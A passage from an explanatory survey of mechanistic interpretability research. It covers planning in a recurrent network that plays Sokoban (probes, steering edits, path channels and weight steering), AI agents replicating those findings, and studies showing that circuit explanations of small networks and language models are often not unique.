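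Researchers soon applied steering vectors to language models, where the vectors are now an established way to change behaviour without retraining. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), for example, uses them to help language-model agents carry out multi-step tasks.

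## Testing whether an agent plans

The maze network computes each move from the current image alone, so it cannot choose a series of moves and then carry it out. A network with memory could, but it is difficult to show that one does, because good rules of thumb can also produce moves that look planned. Researchers have studied this problem closely in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

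### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled board and has to push every box onto a target. The levels in these studies have an 8×8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. It has about 120 steps to finish.

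Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to test whether a network could learn to plan without built-in planning machinery. Its training is model-free, meaning it is not given a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. Like the maze network, it learns from reward alone.

An LSTM is a layer with a memory. Each time it runs, it computes how much of the old memory to keep and what to add. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a stack of grids, called channels, and the layer updates it by convolution. The DRC network has three such layers. Each has 32 channels of 8×8, so every square of the board has 32 numbers in each layer. Before each move, all three layers run three times with the same weights, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first. Each of these runs is called a tick. The memory carries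 over from tick to tick and from move to move.

### Behaviour that looks like planning

Many definitions of planning require an agent to simulate possible futures with an explicit model. Guez and colleagues objected that this might exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They instead defined planning by its effects, saying that a planner should handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and perform better with more computing time.

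After a billion training steps, the DRC network solved 99 percent of unseen levels. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56 and 84 percent. But a large residual network solved 96 percent, even though it has no memory to carry a plan from one move to the next. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how a network chooses its moves.

Giving the agent extra time to compute is a more informative test. Researchers can make it stand still at the start of a level while its network keeps running. Each step spent this way, called a "thinking step", adds three ticks of computation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that six thinking steps raised the success rate of a DRC network by 4.7 percent, and that levels with longer solutions benefited more. In levels where a hasty first push can block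 the rest of the solution, the network without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

Their agent also sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push. During these cycles, the future box moves that a probe could read from the network changed 60 percent faster than at other times. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1 points, so four extra steps lost 0.4 points. Ignoring discounting, those steps increase the expected return if they raise the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than four percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network that could wait in place for a smaller penalty. It spent a larger share of its cycle steps waiting, but the total number of cycle steps stayed the same, which suggests that circling serves to gain time.

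Rules of thumb could still explain all of this. Suppose the network had learned never to push a box into a passage that leads to another box. To apply this rule, it would have to work out where the passage leads. That could take several ticks, because the memory is blank at the start of a level and a 3×3 convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. (Each layer also receives a pooled summary of the whole board, but pooling discards positions.) Extra time would then improve the network's play, and training would reward pacing before a risky push, even if the network never represented a series of future moves.

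### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues therefore looked for planning inside a DRC network, which they had trained themselves and which solved 97.3 percent of unseen levels. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. Its plans influence what it does.

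Under this definition, the agent must predict the consequences of its actions, but it can do so without an explicit model of the world. Without the second condition, an agent that looked up a memorized route and followed it would also count as planning.

### A map of future moves

To look for plans, Bush and colleagues first guessed that the network represents them as two labels on each square of the board. One label gives the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended.

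Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes, each with 160 weights, to predict a square's label from its 32 numbers in one layer. A probe that always answered "never" would be right for roughly four fifths of squares in the agent's case and nine tenths in the boxes' case, so they scored the probes by macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each label, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right, and recall R is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and the macro F1 score is the unweighted average over the five labels. The table gives scores calculated from their results for each label, with the range over the three layers.

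| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network's memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Network's memory, 3×3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because it receives only the contents of that square, such as a wall or a box. The comparison with 3×3 patches is more useful. Including the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but adds little to the score of a probe on the network's memory, so the network seems to store each label at the square it describes. Probing an untrained network of the same design would be a further control. The training checkpoints come close to providing that control, and their probe scores rose mostly early in training.

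Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves. The probes for this had 10,240 weights and read a layer's whole memory, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the observation. The network's plan is apparently more like a map with arrows than a list of instructions. Such a map does not directly give the order of the moves, so it meets the first condition only if it counts as a sequence of actions. Taufeeque and colleagues count it as one, arguing that the box pushes contain most of the information needed to solve a level. On hard levels, their probe predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy.

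### Fifteen extra ticks

If the network builds its plan step by step, the map should improve while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and read the map after each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 score rose over these ticks in all three layers.

This score measures how well the map predicts what the agent later does. It would rise whenever the network settled on a course of action, whether good or bad. A map that led to a box stuck in a corner would score perfectly if the agent followed it. Evidence that extra time improves the plans therefore has to come from the additional levels the agent solves.

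A test with corridors connects the two. In each level of the test, a box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor. A second target lies at the entrance, with a box next to it and the agent next to the box. Pushing that box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths (2, 6, 10 and 14 squares). The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of them. In examples with the longest corridor, the map at first showed the bad push. A path then grew back from the far end, and the planned push changed when the path reached the entrance.

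The steady relation between corridor length and time is hard to explain by a general benefit of waiting. But it is consistent with a process simpler than planning, in which a warning spreads along the corridor from the far box and stops the push when it arrives. The evidence for a plan rather than just a warning is the arrows on the map, so it matters whether they affect the agent's moves.

### Steering the agent onto the longer route

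To find out, Bush and colleagues wrote their own arrows into the network's memory. Let g be the 32 numbers at one square, and let wₖ be the probe's weights for label k. The edit is

g′ = g + wₖ.

The edit raises the probe's score for label k from wₖ·g to wₖ·g + ‖wₖ‖², where ‖wₖ‖ is the length of wₖ, so a vector of length 2 raises the score by 4. If the network reads the label the same way the probe does, it should now act as if that square had label k.

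The researchers tried this in levels with a short route and a long one. The routes are for walking to the boxes in one set of levels and for pushing a box to a target in the other. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and an arrow to the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar length from probes with random weights. The table shows the average success rate in percent and the standard deviation over five probes.

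| Layer | Agent route, trained probes | Agent route, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained probes did better in every case, but the random ones did surprisingly well. The random probes' success rates also varied widely. Since a success rate can't be negative, an average of 27.8 percent with a standard deviation of 37.9 is possible only if at least one of the five random probes sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. The random probes probably did well because these levels offer only two routes, so any vector that disrupts the network's memory along the short route may be enough to put the agent on the long one.

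The box routes in layer 3 are therefore the best evidence, with 80.6 percent against 4.1 percent. The box routes in layer 1 are the weakest, with a gap of 25 percentage points. The very small spread among the five trained probes gives little reason for confidence, because they all learned nearly the same task from the same data. The 200 levels in each set are also rotated and reflected copies of only 25 designs.

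Leaving out the "never" vectors makes the test stricter, because the researchers then only add arrows to the long route and leave the short one unchanged. Success rates fell, much further for agent routes than for box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". The high success rates for agent routes with the "never" vectors included therefore depend heavily on blocking the short route.

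Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on hard levels from the standard collection. Their more careful formula raises the probe's score for the chosen label to a fixed value and sets the scores for the other labels to zero. Changing a box's arrow made the box go the new way 49.3 percent of the time, but changing the agent's arrow worked only 7.1 percent of the time. Bush and colleagues edited whole routes and counted solved levels, so the two experiments measure different things. Still, the box arrows clearly influence behaviour in ordinary levels, while the evidence for the agent arrows comes mostly from levels built for the purpose.

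### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. Copies with more accurate maps gained more from the extra time, as did copies whose maps improved more over the 15 ticks.

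They take this as evidence that the network uses the maps to plan. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, and two quantities that both rise will be correlated even if neither depends on the other. The second correlation is more specific, though it has the same weakness. Taufeeque and colleagues followed their network for longer and found that the benefit of thinking time later shrank on medium levels and grew on hard ones. It probably shrank because the network had learned to solve most medium levels without extra time. The benefit alone is therefore a poor measure of planning ability. Comparing many networks at the same stage of training would be a better test than comparing one network with its earlier versions.

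### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The probes measure the first condition and the edits measure the third. For the second, Bush and colleagues rely mainly on pictures of plans changing. In one level, the arrows at first lead a box down a short corridor to a nearby target. This route wouldn't work, because the box would block the corridor and the agent couldn't get behind it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, those arrows disappear and a longer route replaces them. In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target until one of the routes switches to a different target.

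Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When they blocked a planned route, the network formed a new one in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched to that route in three examples and kept the longer one in two. A network that compared routes by length should have switched in all five. The two failures suggest that the network repairs blocked routes more reliably than it searches for shorter ones.

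The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see, and they did not report how often such revisions occur in ordinary levels. The pictures also don't show whether the network evaluates routes or does something simpler. If walls weaken nearby arrows and stronger routes suppress weaker ones, bad routes will tend to vanish without the network predicting how the level would turn out.

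A further experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closer to measuring evaluation. They built 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without thinking time. They then added a single arrow for the agent at the corridor entrance, to represent the conclusion that the agent must walk through. This edit was highly successful in layer 2, and the agent moved the box out of the way. Since editing only the agent's path changed what happened to the box, the network must somehow represent that a box on that square would be a problem. Editing the box's arrow in the same layer worked no better than random vectors. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or just after it. Detecting such a conflict is a prediction of consequences, though a very short one, and the levels all share one basic design.

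Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found no sign of this. They could not find a value for each plan using probes, they saw no evidence of several plans represented at once, and the benefit of thinking time was unrelated to how much work a standard search algorithm needed on the same level. They have low confidence in this conclusion, because the network might search in a way their tests missed.

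They noticed that edits to a box's arrow often failed when the new direction would have jammed the box against a wall, which would suggest that the network rejects bad pushes. To allow for this, they also counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, and the success rate rose from 49.3 to 82.5 percent. This increase is not evidence that the network rejects bad pushes, because three independent attempts with a 49.3 percent chance each would produce at least one success 87 percent of the time. Comparing success rates for safe and jamming directions would test directly whether it does.

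A fuller test of evaluation would use many pairs of randomly generated levels. Both levels in a pair would have the same obvious route, but a single wall some distance away would make it useless in one of them. Researchers could count how often the network maps the route in both levels and then drops it only where it is useless. Placing the wall farther away would show how far ahead the network predicts.

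### AI agents repeat the investigation

In October 2026, Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI agents could find these results for themselves. They gave six agents the game and a trained network, and asked whether the network forms plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. The agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and worked in Station, a simulated research community where they ran experiments and read one another's papers. They had no internet access and did not receive the findings of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 claims.

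Over three runs, Station's agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 claims, or 75.8 percent. They recovered 99.1 percent of the claims about probing, 63.9 percent of those about how plans form and change, and 60.5 percent of those about interventions. Two other systems for automated research, with at least as much time for experiments, recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 percent. These systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which hindered all their later work. Station has a supervisor that keeps agents from abandoning a line of research early, and Station makes them review their own work at intervals. Without these two features, its score fell to 57.9 percent.

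This is encouraging for the original analysis, since others could reach much of it from the same starting point. But it is limited as a replication, because reports earned credit for agreeing with Bush and colleagues, and agents that had shown one of the claims to be wrong would have lost points. Chung also co-wrote both papers. Some of the models may have seen the original, which came out in April 2025, because their training data run to as late as January 2026. Recall alone would not have been enough, though, because each claim needed experimental support, and the models produced few of the findings when simply asked. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and one of the original authors, who did not know which system had written each report, agreed with 64 of 66 of its judgements.

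One of the four claims about plan formation is that the network revises a plan when a route is infeasible or inferior. Another is that it extends its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The agents failed to recover the claim about extending routes, so the 63.9 percent average is possible only if the grader credited the claim about revision at least 56 percent of the time. The checklist did not require the agents to measure how often revision happens, so this adds little to the case for the second condition. Bush and colleagues had inferred from examples that the network extends routes in both directions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found the same process in the weights of a different DRC network, which Taufeeque and colleagues had trained.

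## Recovering the planning algorithm from the weights

Probes can decode the Sokoban network's map of future moves, but they don't show how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of the DRC network from their 2024 study and traced much of the process from the image of the board to the agent's next move.

### Path channels

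The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. The team inspected all of them and gave the name "path channels" to the 59 that mark future moves. For example, a strong activation on one square of a "box-right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Of the 59 path channels, 20 mark box pushes in a single direction, 10 mark the agent's own steps, and 29 mix several directions. Of the other 37 channels, 8 mainly show the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, 8 mark the next action, and 21 have no label.

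To check the labels, the team predicted each channel's activations from 17 features of the squares. Five are visible in the picture, such as whether a square holds a box, and twelve describe future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 using only the five visible features. The channels therefore carry information about the future. But a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so "box-right" is only a rough description of such a channel. The team regards these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't capture a plan that builds up gradually.

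The path channels are also not sharply separated from the rest. Adding the future moves raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels from 0.16 to 0.40, so some of them probably carry parts of the plan too.

### Two boxes on one square

If one box is about to cross a square to the right and another will later cross it on the way down, a map with one arrow per square can't show both moves. The network handles this with two kinds of path channel. Short-term channels are best at predicting moves in the next ten steps or so, and long-term channels are better beyond that. Together they remain accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Given one square where a particular push will happen and another where it won't, the channels rank the first higher more than 95 percent of the time.

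In this example, a long-term channel holds the "down" arrow while a short-term channel holds the "right" arrow. The short-term "down" channel stays inactive because a gate, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies whatever the channel is about to store. The gate's value is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is a weighted sum of other activations. While the "right" arrow is active, it makes x strongly negative. If x is −4, the gate is 0.02 and almost nothing gets through. Once the first box has moved, the "right" arrow disappears. If x then rises to 2, the gate opens to 0.88 and the "down" arrow passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

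### Erasing the plan and rewriting it

If the path channels store the plan, erasing what they have accumulated should make the agent perform worse. To test this, the team ran the network from a blank memory on only the previous picture and copied the resulting activations into a chosen group of channels. Those channels then held only what the network could work out in a single step.

When the team did this to all 59 path channels, the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they did it to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 percent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

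This shows where the network stores its plan between moves, but not which channels it needs for choosing a move. Disabling one of the 37, which responds to boxes and targets, changed the agent's behaviour in 18 of 20 levels. Erasing that channel's earlier values does little harm because the next picture shows the boxes and targets again. The 10.5 percent loss is harder to explain, and suggests that the other channels also store something useful.

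The team also edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative actions.

| What the team edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, before pooling | 98.9% |
| Channels for the next action, after pooling | 99.7% |
| Box path channels | 86.3 ± 2.1% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 ± 2.1% |
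| Box moves, using the 2024 probes | 82.5 ± 2.5% |
| Agent moves, using the 2024 probes | 20.7 ± 0.7% |

The channels do much better than the probes for the agent's own moves, but only slightly better for box moves, where the difference is small relative to the uncertainty. The team attributes the agent channels' low score of 53.2 percent to having included moments when the agent was pushing a box, during which these channels do not affect the action. This is a good reason for the agent channels to score lower than the box channels, but it does not explain why the probes score lower still. The probes may have found directions in the activations that predict the agent's moves but are not the ones the network mainly uses.

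### How the network builds a path

The weights that carry information from one channel to another form a small grid called a kernel. The team examined these kernels and identified four operations that together produce a path for a box.

1. **Starting.** Kernels in the encoder, the part of the network that first processes the picture, detect boxes and targets a few squares away. They mark squares ahead of a box in each channel's direction, and squares from which a push in that direction would lead to a target.
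2. **Extending.** Some kernels copy an activation one square further in the channel's own direction, and others copy it one square back. Paths therefore grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels pass activations between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. Because the straight kernels are stronger, a path tends to turn only where it can't continue straight ahead.
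3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values. The extension kernels spread these values along the path just as they spread positive ones, so a path that runs into a wall weakens from that end back to where it began.
4. **Competing.** At each square, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest one wins. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can keep a plan for later.

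The agent then has to carry out the plan. One agent-down channel copies a box-down channel, shifted one square up, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. Four further channels keep only the arrow on the agent's current square. Max-pooling spreads that arrow across the whole board, and the final layers turn it into an action. After the move, kernels that detect the new positions of the agent and any box it pushed cancel the arrow the agent just followed.

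Nobody gave the network the rules of Sokoban, but its extension kernels encode the rule that a push to the right moves the box one square to the right. The team therefore describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the state of the game.

### A small example by hand

In the following grid, the box can reach the target by going down and then right. Going right first leads to a dead end. The agent can walk around the outside of the grid, but the example leaves those squares out.

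| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | box | open | open | wall |
| **b** | open | wall | wall | wall |
| **c** | open | open | target | wall |

The real network has several channels for each direction and weights of many sizes. A calculation by hand can use a simpler model, in which a path grows by one square per round without losing strength, its value becomes −1 when it reaches a wall, and this −1 then travels back along the path, adding to the values already there. Where two directions compete for a square, the weaker one drops to zero while the stronger one is positive. The initial values are arbitrary, except that "right" must start slightly stronger than "down".

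| Round | What happens | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paths start at the box and the target | a1: right 0.6, down 0.5; c2: right 0.6 |
| 1 | "Right" suppresses "down" at a1, and both "right" paths grow | a1: down 0; a2 and c1: right 0.6 |
| 2 | The path from the box grows again | a3: right 0.6 |
| 3 | The path from the box reaches the wall | a4: right −1 |
| 4–6 | The −1 travels back to a3, a2 and a1 | Each in turn: right 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
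| 7 | "Down" recovers at a1 | a1: down 0.5 |
| 8 | The "down" path grows | b1: down 0.5 |
| 9 | The "down" path reaches c1, where "right" is stronger | c1: right 0.6, down 0 |

The surviving arrows (down at a1, down at b1, right at c1 and right at c2) take the box to the target in four pushes. Each square combined only its own value with its neighbours' values, so the network didn't need a list of complete routes. The path from the box met the one from the target at c1.

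### Evidence for pruning and competition

The team saw something similar in a 20×20 level. The path from the target grew upwards past a junction, met a wall, turned, and met another wall. A negative activation then spread back along the path and weakened the upward branch at the junction. Another branch took over, and twelve ticks after the collision the network had a complete path from the box to the target.

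The network's equations suggest how a wall can have this effect. A channel's output is its stored signal multiplied by another gate, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is strongly negative on wall squares. The multiplication makes a path's positive signal negative when it reaches a wall, but changes little where no path arrives because there is little signal to reverse. To test the role of these negative values, the team made the activations at the wall positive. The network then failed to backtrack and planned a path straight through the wall.

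To test competition between routes, the researchers built a level with two equally good ones. Both had similar activations at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes remained active. Zeroing is less of a concern here than it was for channel 55 in the maze network, because the researchers were testing for a specific predicted failure (two surviving routes) and not just worse play. But they designed both levels to make the mechanism visible, so the examples provide little evidence of how often the network has to backtrack in ordinary play.

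### Making the plan reach further

An explanation in terms of weights should also make it possible to improve the network by changing those weights. The team noticed that paths fade after 10 to 15 squares, which rarely matters on the 10×10 boards used in training but stops the network from solving some larger levels. They therefore multiplied the weights that extend paths by a constant, a method they call weight steering.

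Suppose the signal along a path keeps 80 percent of its strength with each square. After 15 squares, 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 percent, is left. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96 percent per square, which leaves 54 percent after 15 squares. With a factor of 1.4, the signal would grow by 12 percent per square until it reached the limits the network's equations put on every activation.

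A factor of 1.2 was enough for the network to solve zig-zag levels of up to 25×25 squares, and with a factor of 1.4 it solved a 40×40 level, which has sixteen times the area of the training levels. The network's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so on larger boards the team used a small probe to read the next action from the last layer's memory. Although the probe's action matches that of the final layers only 77.9 percent of the time, the agent still finished the 40×40 level. The original network failed even with this probe, so the probe can't explain the improvement.

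This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the team worked out from the mechanism which weights to change and that they should make them larger. They report the scaling factors that worked but do not derive them from the mechanism. However, for the zig-zag levels, they describe scaling the weights that carry memory between layers and between ticks. These include the extension kernels but apparently also the kernels through which paths suppress one another, so stronger competition between paths might have contributed to the result. Scaling the two kinds of kernel separately on a large random set of levels would settle this.

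### Four more networks

To test whether the mechanism was specific to one training run, the team trained four more DRC networks with different random seeds and searched them with an automatic method, which labels a channel as a path channel if it predicts future moves well enough. On the original network, the method's box and agent labels matched the hand-made ones with an F1 score of 73.7 percent. It found 38 path channels there, not counting channels that mix directions, and between 28 and 36 in the other four. All five networks had short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards, and most also showed clear competition between directions.

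These kernels are averages over many pairs of channels. When the team plotted the individual kernels between box-down channels in the original network, most did not show the clean pattern. The average is still meaningful because the network adds up the contributions from many kernels. But someone looking at a single kernel would often not recognize its function, and the irregular parts may affect the network's behaviour in ways the explanation leaves out.

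The team also measured when competition appears in training, using

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

where "self" is the average weight between channels for the same direction and "cross" is the average weight between channels for different directions. The measure jumped from −1 to +1 by 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total. At the end of training, the two weights were about 0.5 and −0.2, which gives 0.7/0.7 = 1. However, weights of 0.005 and −0.002 would also give 1. The jump therefore shows when the weights acquired the right signs, and the team's other measurements show that their sizes kept growing long afterwards. The early change of sign fits the finding by Bush and colleagues that probes on their own network improved mostly early in training.

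### Reading weights automatically

This analysis took a lot of work, even though the network has only 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the language model GPT-2 small. In their slides on the project, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest using the network as a test case for automating interpretability.

Language models can recover the algorithm of some small networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated those weights into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

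That network was unusually easy to read because Astra had designed it as a set of rules and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Training usually leaves nearly every weight in use. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had invented, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, including which action did what. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found a similar limit in a different task. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired two failing control networks by editing their weights, but both repaired networks implemented a textbook controller. The Sokoban network combines several difficulties, since its weights come from training, it has a memory, and its algorithm only partly resembles a textbook one.

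### Is this a search towards an objective?

The team's account doesn't explain how the network chooses which box to move first, or why the agent sometimes pushes one box partway, turns to another, and then returns to the first. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and the target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other, and the team does not know why. Sometimes a small change to the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

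The largest gap concerns how the network values its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of search, which they defined strictly as comparing several plans and picking the best. The later work is more positive, because the level with two equal routes shows that the network can represent competing plans at once, which the earlier probes had not revealed. The team also argues that the strength of a path's activations acts as its value, because connections to boxes and targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the strongest path wins. The slides use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

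The caution seems right, because the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, but the strength of a path in the activations does not depend on its length. The network still tends to choose short paths without comparing their lengths, because a short path usually connects to the target first and then suppresses the others. This would also explain why Bush and colleagues' network sometimes kept its original route after they had removed a wall to open a shorter one. The established path would keep suppressing the new one even though the new one was shorter.

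An earlier project by the same group shows that a method of this kind can be simple. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that learned from examples to draw the path between two points in a maze. The network appears to mark the two points as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spread these values until only the connecting path is positive. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but describes its range of goals as too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems.

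The Sokoban network does more than this, because it has to coordinate several boxes and push them in a workable order. The team calls it a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal, which may differ from its training goal. In *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*, a post on the 2024 study, the team writes that it is unclear whether the network would behave as a utility maximizer, an agent that consistently picks whatever scores highest on a single scale.

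Whether this process counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. The network builds candidate paths, drops the ones that fail and settles on one that works, which is enough under a loose definition. The stricter definition from 2024 also requires it to compare the outcomes of complete plans, and there is still little evidence that it does. The team has not found a separate component that stores the objective. From the weights, the goal of putting boxes on targets appears to lie in the kernels that start paths at targets and stop them there. If that is correct, editing those kernels to respond to a different object should make the agent push boxes towards that object instead.

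## Judging whether an explanation is unique, complete and general

The explanation of the Sokoban network fits the network's weights, and researchers used it to identify correctly which weights to change. Even so, another explanation might fit equally well, or this one might omit part of the computation or apply only to networks of one design. Researchers have studied these problems mainly outside games, in language models and in networks small enough to check every possible explanation.

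### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation leave only one candidate. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then searched in two ways for explanations of how the network computes it.

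In one search, researchers looked first for where a network computed XOR, then for how. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections thought to produce a behaviour. The researchers tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, which gives roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

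The other search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched it. For example, XOR of x and y equals (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). On the input (1, 1), both x OR y and x AND y are 1, so the output is 0. If certain neurons hold the value of x AND y, replacing their activations with those from the input (1, 0), where x AND y is 0, should change the output to 1. The team tried only two algorithms, yet 159 ways of matching them to neurons passed all such tests, including at least one for each algorithm.

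Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to about 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Many different explanations fit these networks because XOR has only four possible inputs. A Sokoban network has to choose good moves in thousands of positions, which rules out many more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, though the decline stopped at about four gates. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

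*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues more generally that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some circuits with little in common must produce nearly the same output. These small differences in output won't change the network's decision unless it was already close. The paper proves that such circuits exist but leaves open whether they are different mechanisms or slightly different selections from the same one.

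### Different circuits, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from earlier in the text. For example, after A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, the model should continue with D. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. An automatic method removed connections as long as the output barely changed, and the remaining connections formed the circuit. Three repeats per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

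Connections found in only one band's circuits also helped with the other bands, even though the circuits looked specialized. Two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 to 76 percent of their combined connections, depending on the model. In the largest model, adding the connections found in only one band's circuits to those common to all conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy.

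Much of the variation came from the extraction method. When Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction within one band of the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three circuits, although the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. The method seems to select somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

This finding is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference, so the researchers trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table, with the first token determining which rule applied. In six of these models, disabling different parts confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 79 percent for repeats of the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with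 the other.

So two different circuits can implement the same mechanism. This weakens the first count by Méloux and colleagues more than the second, because some of their explanations differ in the algorithm. Makou and colleagues also can't rule out that the models contain several independent pathways for copying.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept the model and task fixed and varied the analysis. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict.

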